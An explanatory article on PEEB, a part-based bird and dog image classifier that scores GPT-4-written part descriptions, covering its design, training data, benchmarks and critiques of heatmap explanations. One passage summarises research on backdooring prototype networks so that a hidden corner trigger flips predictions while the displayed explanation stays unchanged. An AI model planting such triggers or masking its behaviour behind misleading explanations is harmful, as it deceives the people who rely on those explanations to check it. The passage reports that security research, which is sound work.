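# PEEB: Anh Nguyen's part-based image classifier with editable text descriptions

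## Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

PEEB is an image classifier that identifies a bird's species or a dog's breed from a photograph. It locates the parts of the animal (a bird's throat, wings and tail, for example), scores each part against a short written description, and adds up the scores to choose a class. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) call it explainable and editable because people can read and rewrite the descriptions behind its decisions. Thang Pham, Peijie Chen and Tin Nguyen of Auburn University share first authorship. Seunghyun Yoon and Trung Bui of Adobe Research are co-authors, and the senior author is Anh Nguyen, whom Auburn lists as an associate professor of computer science and software engineering. The team published *PEEB* in June 2024 in the Findings volume of NAACL, a North American conference on computational linguistics.

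The task is fine-grained classification, or telling apart classes that look alike. A male Indigo Bunting and a male Eastern Bluebird are both blue, but the bluebird has a rusty or brick-red throat and breast. That patch covers only a few square centimetres, so a user who wants to know why a classifier confused the two birds needs an explanation at that level of detail.

A neural network turns an image, or a region of one, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents it. To compare two embeddings, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. This sum is called the dot product, and a larger value means a closer match. The raw score of a class is called its logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total, so logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

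CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, applies this arithmetic to images and text together. One network embeds the image, another embeds the text, and both embeddings lie in the same space. To classify a photograph, a user writes a prompt for each class ("a photo of an Indigo Bunting") and picks the class whose prompt embedding has the largest dot product with the image embedding. Adding a class takes one more line of text. The weakness of this method is that it depends on the class name having appeared in the text network's training data. Pham and colleagues compare the name to "a special code", which gives the user nothing to check against the bird.

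### The case for built-in explanations

An explanation added afterwards, or post-hoc explanation, comes from a separate method run after a model has produced its answer. For images, this is usually a heatmap, which colours the pixels that counted for or against the predicted class. A built-in, or ante-hoc, explanation is a step in computing the prediction.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote an influential attack on explanations added afterwards, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Her first argument is about fidelity. A simpler model that explains a black box cannot agree with it everywhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user does not know which ones.

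Even if an explanation model gives the same answers as the original, it may misdescribe how the original works, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could closely match the predictions using a rule about race, even though the original never used race.

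Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a "Siberian husky" and one for the evidence that it is a "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers who display only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

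Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. In predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. Rudin therefore proposes a policy that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

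This argument was not made for bird photographs, and some parts of it apply to them better than others. The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, and Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major performance gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also much harder to define. The point about fidelity applies less well to heatmaps than to a second model, because some heatmaps are exact calculations on the network itself. Their fault is that they omit nearly everything the network does. For images, most of the support for the argument comes from the husky and flute examples.

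### What Nguyen's group found about heatmaps

Anh Nguyen was interested in explanation well before PEEB. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation was funding his work on finding failures of vision systems in simulated 3-D scenes. He told Anthony (2019), in *Auburn Engineering researcher developing 3-D framework to test AI algorithms*, that explanations people can understand are "crucial in gaining users' trust". He then co-wrote two studies that tested whether the standard explanations deserved that trust.

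Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how much a heatmap depends on settings that its user picks more or less arbitrarily. They chose 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 categories, keeping only images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. They then generated heatmaps with seven methods, varying one setting at a time. LIME, which hides random patches of the image and records how the score changes, often produced a different map when they changed only the random seed.

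Another method slides a blank square over the picture and records where the score drops. Its map depends on the size of the square. With a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave an empty map. With a ball 19 pixels wide, large squares marked an area bigger than the ball. The object's size isn't known in advance, so no square size is a safe choice. Changing the square's size by one pixel barely changed how the map looked, but for the ordinary classifiers it made the score for locating the object vary by about 10% of its average. Averages over a whole dataset, which papers commonly report, hide this instability.

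This criticism does not apply to the plain gradient map, which measures how a small change in each pixel would move the score. It has no settings to vary, though it tends to be noisy. Classifiers that had learned to ignore small pixel changes also gave steadier maps, whose accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on average. But those classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet, at 50.94% and 56.25% against 68.86% and 75.59% for the ordinary versions. When two maps conflict, a user who sees one of them has no reason to prefer it, but instability alone does not show which map is wrong.

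In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people, with 320 lay users and 11 machine-learning researchers. (Giang Nguyen led the work; Anh Nguyen was the last author.) Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and judged whether the label was right. Most also saw one of four types of explanation. Two were heatmaps made by examining the classifier, using either GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. The third was a heatmap that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. The fourth was a set of the three training photographs of the predicted class that were nearest to the input image.

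Participants worked either on ImageNet or on Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. The researchers drew equal numbers of images that the classifier had labelled correctly, images that it had mislabelled, and adversarial images, which carry tiny alterations computed to make it fail. The mean accuracy of the lay users over this mixture was:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
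| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the prominent-object heatmap, which ignores the classifier, and the heatmaps that examine it. If both kinds serve people about equally well, any help they gave probably did not come from insight into the classifier's reasoning.

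Heatmaps helped in some cases. On ImageNet, with the adversarial images left out and the rest reweighted to match how often each kind occurs in practice, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. People with confidence scores alone reached 84.79%, and a simple rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold reached 80.79%. On dogs, which most lay users know little about, people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the rule (76.45% against 81.14%), while those with nearest images did slightly better, at 82.88%. On adversarial dog images, any visual explanation tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes. Among the 11 researchers, a very small sample, the six who used nearest images also did better, averaging 76.67% against 68.00% for the five who used GradCAM.

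Three common automatic measures of how well a heatmap locates the object mostly did not correlate with people's accuracy, and the highest correlation was 0.22.

The study supports the claim that people can do more with a concrete comparison than with a coloured region, provided they know enough to make the comparison. It is not evidence in favour of built-in explanations, because it did not test one. The nearest images came from a separate search after the classifier had finished, so they were added afterwards, just as the heatmaps were.

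McAdory (2022), in *AI research leads CSSE assistant professor to NSF CAREER Award*, reports that Nguyen received a five-year, $460,736 National Science Foundation grant to make image classifiers more robust and explainable by using outside knowledge from large collections of text and images. "We want to design AI systems that users can better understand," Nguyen said, so that people could debug, assess and improve them. The PEEB paper, which he co-wrote, argues that explanations must be built in, a position he did not take in McAdory's article. It cites both Rudin and the 2020 study in calling after-the-fact explanations inaccurate and unstable. Pham's (2024) doctoral dissertation at Auburn, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise presents PEEB as a way to tie explanatory text to specific regions of an image.

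### Part prototypes and concept bottlenecks

PEEB borrows from two older designs with built-in explanations. One is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others introduced in 2019. It embeds patches of the input image and compares the embeddings with part prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a typical patch of some class. A final layer weights the similarities to produce the logits. Late in training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch in the training images. The user can then see each match as a pair of pictures, such as a wing in the input image and a similar wing in a training image.

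A person may see two wings in a matched image patch and prototype, but the model compares their vectors, which may be similar for other reasons. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed this with ProtoViT, a recent descendant of ProtoPNet. They trained it on CUB-200, the standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, then replaced its bird prototypes with the closest-matching patches from photographs of cars and retrained the model briefly. The best version's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, and a second version's fell from 86.1% to 83.6%; the smallest lost more, falling from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one case, the manipulated model identified a Least Auklet chiefly because the bird's eye matched a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

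Their other attack was on PIP-Net, a related model, which they trained to sort skin lesions into benign and malignant and bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. They then retrained it with extra copies of the images that had a small mark in one corner and a reversed label, while penalising any change in the internal representation that the explanation draws on. Adding the mark then flipped about 85% of predictions, while the displayed explanation could stay much the same. Ordinary accuracy fell by up to five points. A variant of the attack also changed the explanation to give false evidence for the new answer.

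Both attacks require full access to the model and its data, and neither shows that honestly trained prototype networks develop the same fault by accident. The car result matters even without an attacker, because a model that can identify birds almost as well from headlights and doors does not rely on its prototypes meaning what users think they mean.

Baniecki and Biecek judge concept bottlenecks more favourably. These models first score human-readable concepts, such as the colour of the nape, and then predict from those scores alone. In the original version, people label every training image with its concepts. An attacker has no prototypes to swap, and a named concept is easier to check against the picture than a heatmap, so a hidden trigger should be easier to spot. Baniecki and Biecek argued this from the design and ran no attack on such a model. They also pointed to newer systems, in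 which a language model generates the concepts, as likely to be vulnerable.

LaBo is a system of that newer type. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built it to avoid the cost of expert labels. The language model GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, a smaller model cuts them into short phrases, and a filter strips out the class names. A selection step keeps an equal number of phrases per class, favouring those that fit few other classes and that together cover varied aspects of its appearance. CLIP then scores the image against every phrase, and the score of a class *y* is a weighted sum:

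score(*y*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *w*(*y*, *c*) · (*x* · *t*<sub>c</sub>)

where *x* is the embedding of the image, *t*<sub>c</sub> the embedding of phrase *c*, and *w*(*y*, *c*) a weight, learned from labelled images, for how much that phrase counts towards that class.

The embedding *x* covers the whole photograph, so a LaBo user can see that "brown head with white stripes" scored highly but cannot tell whether the score came from the head, the back or the foliage behind the bird. The user also cannot add a species by describing it, because a new class has no weights until someone trains them. ProtoPNet shows which region mattered, but its prototypes are vectors, so the user cannot read them as text or rewrite them if they are wrong.

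PEEB scores each description against the part of the image it describes, such as the throat, and has no table of class weights to retrain. Pham and colleagues present this as the best of both designs. But PEEB lacks the safeguard that human labels give the original concept bottleneck. GPT-4 writes PEEB's descriptors, and no person marks which of them are true of a given training image, so a high score for "throat: bright red plumage" is not by itself evidence that the model has responded to a red throat.

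## How PEEB turns part descriptions into a decision

PEEB needs twelve short texts for every species on its list before it can classify a photograph. Pham and colleagues got them from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Their prompt names twelve parts of a bird (back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eyes, legs, wings, nape, tail and throat) and asks for a short visual phrase about each part of one species. The team derived these twelve from the 15 parts marked in CUB-200 by merging left and right, so a bird's two wings count as one part.

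Each phrase is a descriptor. GPT-4 wrote twelve for the Cardinal, including "crown: distinctive red crest" and "beak: stout, conical, and orange". Some are generic, such as "small, black, and alert" for the eyes, which would suit hundreds of species. Others describe more than their own part, such as "bright red with sharp delineation from white belly" for the throat.

GPT-4 wrote the descriptors from the species name, without a photograph. PEEB then compares photographs only with the descriptors, so a species with an obscure name is at no disadvantage as long as GPT-4 or a person can describe it.

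### From photograph to class score

PEEB's image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides the photograph into a grid of square patches and produces one embedding for each patch. Its layers mix information between patches, so the embedding of a patch on the throat also contains some information about the rest of the photograph.

PEEB then finds the parts. A text encoder embeds the twelve part names ("throat", "wings" and so on). A small layer called the Linear Projection shortens the patch embeddings from 768 numbers to 512, the length of the text embeddings in the basic version of PEEB. For each part name, PEEB selects the patch whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the name's embedding, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. "Crown" and "forehead" can be matched to the same patch, and every name is matched to a patch even if the part is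 out of view.

PEEB passes each selected embedding, in its original 768-number form, to two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), each a stack of three simple network layers. The Box MLP converts the embedding into four numbers, which give the centre coordinates, width and height of a box on the photograph. The Part MLP converts the same embedding into 512 numbers that the program can compare with a descriptor.

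PEEB computes a part's box and its score separately from the same embedding, so the box has no effect on the score. That embedding can contain information from pixels outside the box. A high throat score beside a box around the throat therefore doesn't mean that PEEB cropped the throat and scored only those pixels.

The last step is a sum. For a class *c*,

logit(*c*) = Σ<sub>*i* = 1…12</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub> · *t*<sub>*c*,*i*</sub>

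where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the Part MLP's output for part *i* of the photographed bird, and *t*<sub>*c*,*i*</sub> is the embedding of class *c*'s descriptor for that part. The program compares the throat only with throat descriptors and the wings only with wing descriptors. The class with the largest sum wins.

This formula lets a user add a class without retraining. An ordinary classifier ends in a layer of learned weights for each class, so adding a class requires training on labelled photographs, as it does with LaBo. In PEEB, only the text is specific to a class. To add a 201st species to the 200 in CUB-200, a user writes twelve phrases, the text encoder embeds them, and the program computes one more sum. Rewriting or deleting a class is just as easy. A user can also drop a part from every class by leaving its term out of the sum.

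### Adding the Eastern Bluebird

Pham and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, a species missing from CUB-200. With only the 200 CUB species to choose from, PEEB picked Indigo Bunting, whose twelve part scores add up to 6.26. The researchers copied Indigo Bunting's descriptors into a new class called Eastern Bluebird, then rewrote the ones for throat and wings after consulting an online bird guide. Both scores rose:

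| | Indigo Bunting | Eastern Bluebird (edited copy) |
|---|---|---|
| Throat | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Wings | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Other ten parts together | 5.39 | 5.39 |
| Logit | 6.26 | 6.56 |
| Probability | 0.0331 | 0.0445 |

The ten unedited descriptors have the same scores in both classes, so the 0.30 gap between the classes' logits comes entirely from the two edits, with 0.13 from the throat and 0.17 from the wings. Under softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits. Here that is *e*<sup>0.30</sup>, or about 1.35, which matches the reported probabilities to within rounding.

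The winner's probability is under 5%, and the other 199 species share about 92%. They don't need high scores for this, since a logit of 4.3 each would be enough. Part scores in this example are fractions of 1, so the logits stay within a narrow range and the many losing classes together get most of the probability. The winner's probability is useful for ranking it against other species, but 0.0445 is not the chance that the answer is right.

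The example was also easier than it looks, because the copied class started with the same total as Indigo Bunting, which already outscored the other 199 classes. Any edit that raised the copy's total would have changed the answer, and the throat edit alone would have been enough. Both scores did move in the right direction, which is encouraging.

The edited text is also wrong about the breast. All About Birds' *Eastern Bluebird Similar Species Comparison* describes the male as rusty or brick-red on both the throat and the breast, but the new class keeps "breast: vivid blue hue" from the bunting. PEEB therefore reached the right answer with a partly false explanation.

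The Indigo Bunting and bluebird classes share ten descriptors, so the edited classifier might start to label real Indigo Buntings as bluebirds. One photograph is not enough to tell whether it would. Pham and colleagues call the bluebird an unseen class, and it is absent from CUB-200. But PEEB first trained on a collection that covers nearly every known bird species, so that training probably included bluebird photographs paired with GPT-4's descriptors.

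### Training

PEEB is built on OWL-ViT, a 2022 detector that draws boxes around the objects named in a text prompt. It reuses OWL-ViT's image encoder, text encoder, Linear Projection and Box MLP with their trained weights. Only the Part MLP is new, and its weights start out random. In early experiments, Pham and colleagues trained only the Part MLP and got poor accuracy, so they also retrained the image encoder, Linear Projection and Box MLP.

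Nguyen's team kept the text encoder frozen during training to preserve its ability to handle descriptions of birds outside the training data. A phrase therefore has the same embedding before and after training. Training changes only the image side, which has to learn to produce part embeddings close to those of the right phrases.

PEEB is trained to match parts with descriptors, select the right patches, and draw the boxes. When the researchers trained it on all three tasks at once, it improved very slowly on held-out images. They suspected that the matching losses conflicted with the box loss, so they split pre-training into two stages.

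Stage 1 trains the image encoder and the Part MLP to match parts with descriptors. An unmodified copy of OWL-ViT acts as a teacher and selects the twelve patches. This keeps the selection steady while PEEB's own encoder is changing. Each batch holds 32 photographs and the descriptors of 48 classes. From these the program builds a table *S* with a row for each part embedding and a column for each descriptor, and fills each cell with a dot product. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

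*L* = −½ ( Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> log *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> log *Q*<sub>*ij*</sub> )

where *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 if descriptor *j* belongs to part *i* and 0 otherwise. Applying softmax across each row of *S* gives *P*, so *P*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability of picking descriptor *j* for part *i*. Applying it down each column gives *Q*, the probability of picking part *i* for descriptor *j*. The negative logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1, 0.69 when it is a half and 4.6 when it is a hundredth. Training therefore pushes up the dot products of true pairs and pushes down the rest. This is a contrastive loss, and CLIP trained on the same kind, with whole images and their captions in place of parts and descriptors.

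This stage works on parts, but species information still reaches the model through the text, because a photograph's label determines which twelve descriptors count as its true pairs. Pham and colleagues' statement that the model "has not seen the species labels of images" is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

Stage 2 trains PEEB to work without its teacher. The image encoder is frozen, and the Linear Projection learns to select the same patches as the teacher. Its loss has the same form as the one above, but it uses part names instead of descriptors and treats the teacher's selections, converted to ones and zeros, as the correct answers. The Box MLP learns to predict the boxes that users see by copying the teacher's guesses, because no one has drawn boxes by hand around the parts of all these birds.

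The box loss is the average of two terms. One is the distance between the coordinates of the predicted box and those of the teacher's box. The other depends on intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This measure is 0 for any two boxes that do not overlap, however far apart they are. PEEB uses a generalised version that falls as the gap between them grows. It finds the smallest box that encloses both and subtracts the fraction of that box that neither one covers. For example, two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, side by side, get 0 if they touch and −0.33 if there is a gap of 10 pixels between them.

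Pre-training took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia processors. The pre-trained PEEB can already classify birds and display its part scores. To raise accuracy on a particular dataset, the researchers finetuned it, which took two to four hours on one processor. Finetuning jointly trains every component except the text encoder. It keeps the losses for selecting patches and drawing boxes, but replaces the contrastive loss with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that PEEB assigns to the correct class.

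That replacement could make the part scores less reliable as an explanation. The contrastive loss rewards each match between a part and its descriptor, whereas the finetuning loss depends only on the sum of the part scores. A throat score could stop reflecting what the throat looks like, and the loss would not penalize this as long as the total still favoured the right species.

### Bird-11K and Dog-140

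Contrastive training needs many images and many different descriptions. The public bird datasets that Pham and colleagues found each had fewer than 100,000 images and fewer than 1,500 species. They combined seven of them with about 55,000 photographs from the Macaulay Library at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. The Macaulay photographs alone cover 10,534 species, with about five images of each. The combined dataset, Bird-11K, had 440,934 images before filtering.

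The team then removed images in which the bird was too small for its parts to be visible. They ran the large version of OWL-ViT with the prompt "bird" and dropped any image where the detected box was smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. This filter was probably reliable, because on CUB-200 the detector's boxes had an average intersection over union of 0.91 with human-drawn boxes around whole birds. The team also removed vague labels such as "Cardinal", which could mean a Northern Cardinal or a Yellow Cardinal, which need different descriptors. This left 294,528 images in 10,811 classes.

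In Bird-11K, 80% of the classes supply only 13.46% of the images, so for most of the world's bird species, PEEB had little more than a few photographs and GPT-4's text to learn from. For their tests, the researchers made versions of Bird-11K that leave out either the test photographs or every species in the test dataset. They released a script that rebuilds the collection instead of republishing images from the existing datasets.

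PEEB uses the same method for dogs, with a dataset called Dog-140. This dataset merges 189 dog classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, with the 120 in Stanford Dogs, following the breed list of the Fédération Cynologique Internationale, an international kennel federation. It has 206,076 images in 140 classes, most of which have between 1,000 and 2,000 images. PEEB uses six parts for dogs instead of twelve, so the logit is a sum of six terms. Head, body, legs and tail come from an existing dataset of labelled parts, and the team added muzzle and ears after looking through the photographs. In one example, PEEB chose Alaskan Malamute with a probability of 0.199, and Cairn Terrier lost mainly because the dog's ears and body both scored 0.000 against the terrier's descriptors.

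### Limits of the design

The sum gives every part the same weight. LaBo can learn that one phrase matters more than another for a given class, but PEEB trades that ability for classes that need no training. Six of the twelve parts (beak, crown, forehead, eyes, nape and throat) are on the head or neck, so half the terms describe a small area of the bird. A part's influence depends on how much its score varies between classes. If hundreds of species have "small, black" eyes, the eyes add almost the same amount to each total and barely help tell those species apart. But a user who knows that the throat and breast separate a bluebird from a bunting cannot give those parts more weight.

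Some useful features don't fit any of the twelve parts. All About Birds calls the Eastern Bluebird a small thrush, but no part covers overall size. The guide also describes females as dull bluish grey above, while PEEB has only one set of descriptors per species. A user could write separate classes for males and females, since the formula does not require a class to be a species.

PEEB also scores parts that are hidden in the photograph. If a bird has its back to the camera, the program still selects a patch for "breast", draws a box there and adds a score. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can be above zero and make classes harder to separate. They suggest training PEEB further on images with missing parts, so that it learns to score those parts at zero. Without that training, a user has to check the boxes against the photograph to see which of the twelve scores refer to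 visible parts.

The text encoder limits what a user can express. It was trained on images and captions from the Internet, so it may miss distinctions that matter to birdwatchers. Pham and colleagues also report that it handles "and", "or" and negation poorly, and that it has trouble with binding, which means matching each property to the right thing. It could represent "wings without white bars" in nearly the same way as "wings with white bars". Splitting the description by part should reduce the binding problem, because "black" in the crown descriptor can't be applied to the throat. The problem remains within a single descriptor, such as the Cardinal's "red with black and white accents".

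These weaknesses affect edits as much as GPT-4's original text, since the same encoder processes both. The safest edit is probably a plain description of what a part looks like. Pham and colleagues note that PEEB could use a different text encoder, but a new encoder would map phrases to a different space, so the image side would need retraining to match them.

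## How accurate PEEB is and whether it uses its descriptions

A descriptor helps explain PEEB's decision only if changing the descriptor can change the decision. Pham and colleagues tested this on CUB-200 by shuffling the text, giving each species phrases written for other species. They ran the same test on a classifier that Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick published in 2023, which adds phrases from the language model GPT-3 to CLIP's class-name prompts ("a photo of a Blue Jay, which has a crest on its head"). This classifier compares the whole photograph with each prompt for a class and averages the results.

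| Accuracy on CUB-200 | Original descriptors | Shuffled descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Menon-Vondrick, with class names | 53.78% | 52.88% |
| Menon-Vondrick, without class names | 5.89% | 0.59% |
| PEEB, which uses no class names | 64.33% | 0.88% |

Shuffling the descriptions made PEEB lose almost all of its accuracy above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The Menon-Vondrick classifier lost less than a percentage point as long as the names stayed in the prompts. In one example, both classifiers correctly labelled a photograph of a Blue Jay. After the shuffle, the Menon-Vondrick classifier still chose Blue Jay, although the phrases attached to that name now described a dove. PEEB switched to Least Tern, whose phrases now described a blue bird.

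A second test replaced the common names in the prompts with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for Painted Bunting. CLIP's accuracy fell from 52.02% to 5.95%, and the Menon-Vondrick classifier's fell from 53.78% to 7.66%. PEEB was unaffected because it doesn't use names.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, found the same dependence on names when they rebuilt the Menon-Vondrick classifier with descriptions from the newer GPT-4o. It scored 53.61% on CUB-200, and 52.47% when random words or characters replaced the descriptions. With the GPT-4o descriptions but no class names, it scored 4.45%. Accuracy without names rose to 18.62% when they asked GPT-4o what distinguishes each species from the ones most similar to it, so the low score was partly due to the earlier descriptions rather than to CLIP.

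The shuffle shows that PEEB's decisions depend on the text, but PEEB's design made this result almost inevitable, because moving the descriptors between classes amounts to moving the labels. The Menon-Vondrick classifier's accuracy also fell to chance once its prompts contained no names.

The loss of accuracy when the descriptions are shuffled doesn't show that PEEB uses words the way people do. If every phrase had been replaced with an arbitrary code before training, the network could still have learned which codes go with photographs of Blue Jays, and shuffling the codes would have ruined its accuracy just as thoroughly. PEEB seems to have learned at least one phrase in a similar way. GPT-4 used "soft, creamy white" to describe the pure blue belly of the Blue Bunting, the cinnamon belly of a quail and the yellow belly of a flycatcher. Pham and colleagues concluded that "creamy white" has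 a different meaning in PEEB than it has for people.

### Species left out of training

New species are a better test of whether PEEB uses the meaning of its descriptions, because arbitrary codes would be useless for a species it had never trained on. "Zero-shot" can refer to a strict test, in which none of the tested classes appeared in training, or a generalized one, in which they may have.

PEEB's 64.33% accuracy comes from a generalized test, for which Pham and colleagues removed CUB-200's test photographs from pre-training but kept other photographs of the same 200 species, paired with the descriptors PEEB used in the test. They also ran a strict test. The table includes two larger collections, NABirds (555 classes) and the bird portion of iNaturalist (1,486 classes).

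| | CUB-200 | NABirds | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, common names | 52.02% | 39.35% | 16.36% |
| CLIP, scientific names | 5.95% | 4.73% | 2.03% |
| Menon-Vondrick, common names | 53.78% | 41.01% | 17.57% |
| Menon-Vondrick, scientific names | 7.66% | 6.27% | 2.87% |
| PEEB, generalized test | 64.33% | 69.03% | 25.74% |
| PEEB, strict test | 17.90% | 7.47% | – |

In their abstract, Pham and colleagues claim a "10-fold increase" in accuracy over CLIP when the class names are unknown. They get this figure by dividing PEEB's generalized score (64.33) by CLIP's score with scientific names (5.95). But PEEB had trained on the tested species and their descriptors, while CLIP was prompted with words that were rare in its training data. With PEEB's strict score, the increase is threefold on CUB-200 and 1.6-fold on NABirds. PEEB beats the Menon-Vondrick classifier on NABirds by only 1.2 points.

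Even that comparison is imperfect, because CLIP probably trained on photographs of these birds labeled with their common names. Lee and colleagues got 18.62% from CLIP using better descriptions and no names, which is slightly above PEEB's strict score, but the same doubt about CLIP's training applies.

PEEB's accuracy fell from 64.33% to 17.90% even though the version in the strict test trained on 244,182 photographs, slightly more than the 234,693 used for the generalized test. Most of its accuracy on familiar species therefore seems to depend on having trained on those species' own phrases and photographs together. But 17.90% is about 36 times the chance rate, so some of what PEEB learned about words does carry over to new birds. The NABirds score is much lower, but that test has 555 classes, so the score is about 41 times chance.

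Pham and colleagues also used an easy and a hard way of dividing the species, which Mohamed Elhoseiny and colleagues proposed in 2017. The tested species have close relatives among the training species in the easy division but not in the hard one. Pham and colleagues again pre-trained PEEB without any species from the test dataset, then finetuned it on the training species of each division.

| | CUB-200, easy | CUB-200, hard | NABirds, easy | NABirds, hard |
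|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEEB | 44.66% | 20.31% | 28.26% | 24.34% |
| Best of six earlier methods | 48.57% | 15.50% | 40.80% | 10.23% |

PEEB leads only on the hard divisions. On the easy division of NABirds, it came last of the seven methods, eight points behind the next worst. Pham and colleagues call it "competitive" there, which is too generous. They suggest that PEEB does well on distant species because it can recombine what it has learned about separate parts.

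PEEB's pre-training is another possible explanation, because Bird-11K still contained thousands of species that are not in the test dataset. A hard division is meant to keep a model from learning from close relatives of the test species. But if it holds back every albatross in CUB-200, for example, PEEB could still have trained on albatrosses from elsewhere in the world.

PEEB was also much more accurate on species used in finetuning under a third split, by Zeynep Akata and colleagues. On those species it beat CLORE, a CLIP-based method, by 15 points (80.78% against 65.80%). On unseen species its lead was under three points (41.74% against 39.10%).

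### Accuracy after finetuning

Many users have a fixed list of species and labelled photographs of each, so the relevant figure for them is accuracy after finetuning. Pham and colleagues compared PEEB's finetuned accuracy with published results for other classifiers. Size means the number of learned weights.

| Classifier | Size (millions) | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| PEEB, no pre-training on Bird-11K | 155 | 77.80% |
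| PEEB, pre-trained | 155 | 86.73% |
| PEEB, pre-trained, higher resolution | 155 | 88.80% |
| Original concept bottleneck | 11 | 80.10% |
| LaBo | 427 | 81.90% |
| ProtoPNet | 22 | 84.04% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 23 | 86.40% |
| ViT-Net | 26 | 90.10% |

The higher-resolution version divides the photograph into patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32. With 32-pixel patches, PEEB's lead over Deformable ProtoPNet, a 2022 successor to ProtoPNet, is 0.33 points, or about 19 of the 5,794 test photographs. PEEB is also more than six times as large and was pre-trained on a huge collection of extra bird photographs. Without this pre-training, it scored below all five part-based classifiers in the comparison. The results show that a classifier with editable text can reach about the same accuracy as prototype networks if it has enough data. They don't show that scoring parts against text is more accurate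 than using part prototypes, because no prototype network in the comparison had the same pre-training.

Pham and colleagues call PEEB the most accurate explainable classifier on CUB-200 and list ViT-Net among the black boxes. But the title of the ViT-Net paper describes the model as interpretable. If ViT-Net counts as explainable, PEEB ranks second.

On Stanford Dogs, PEEB reached 92.20% accuracy, against 86.50% for Deformable ProtoPNet and 97.00% for SR-GNN, the best black-box model in the comparison. The dog result calls for caution because the researchers do not say whether they removed the Stanford Dogs test images from Dog-140, the pre-training data for dogs, although they specify which test sets they removed for birds. Even if they did remove them, copies might have remained, because Stanford Dogs took its photographs from ImageNet and Dog-140 also draws on ImageNet-21K.

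If test images remained, PEEB would have trained on them with the right descriptors attached, and 92.20% would be too high. The paper is also unclear about how much pre-training achieved by itself. According to the text, PEEB scored 87.38% on dogs without finetuning, but a table lists 87.37% as the score with finetuning. Without pre-training, PEEB scored 74.17%.

### Whether the part scores come from the parts

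Accuracy alone cannot show that a throat score reflects the throat. Pham and colleagues came closer to this question when they dropped parts from the sum. They ranked the twelve parts by how often they are visible in CUB-200 and tested the pre-trained PEEB with only some of them:

| Parts used | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most often visible | 45.44% | 56.48% | 59.89% | 61.32% | 64.33% |
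| Least often visible | 37.02% | 55.51% | 60.04% | 61.13% | 64.33% |

PEEB is more accurate when it uses more parts, as it should be if each part adds evidence. Even with a single part and a single phrase, it picks the right species out of 200 more than a third of the time, which is surprising because GPT-4's phrases are often generic.

One possible reason is that the embedding selected for one part also carries information about the rest of the bird. PEEB may also have learned to treat a phrase as a label for the species it was paired with. Both would raise accuracy but make the part scores less trustworthy as an explanation. The paper's diagnostics don't include a direct test, which would cover the throat in a photograph and check whether the throat score falls more than the other eleven part scores.

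Pham and colleagues checked the boxes against CUB-200, where people had marked a point on each visible part. They counted a box as wrong if it did not contain the point. The average error rate was 16.14% when PEEB identified the bird correctly and 16.52% when it did not. They inferred that most misidentifications come from poor matching of parts to descriptors rather than from misplaced boxes.

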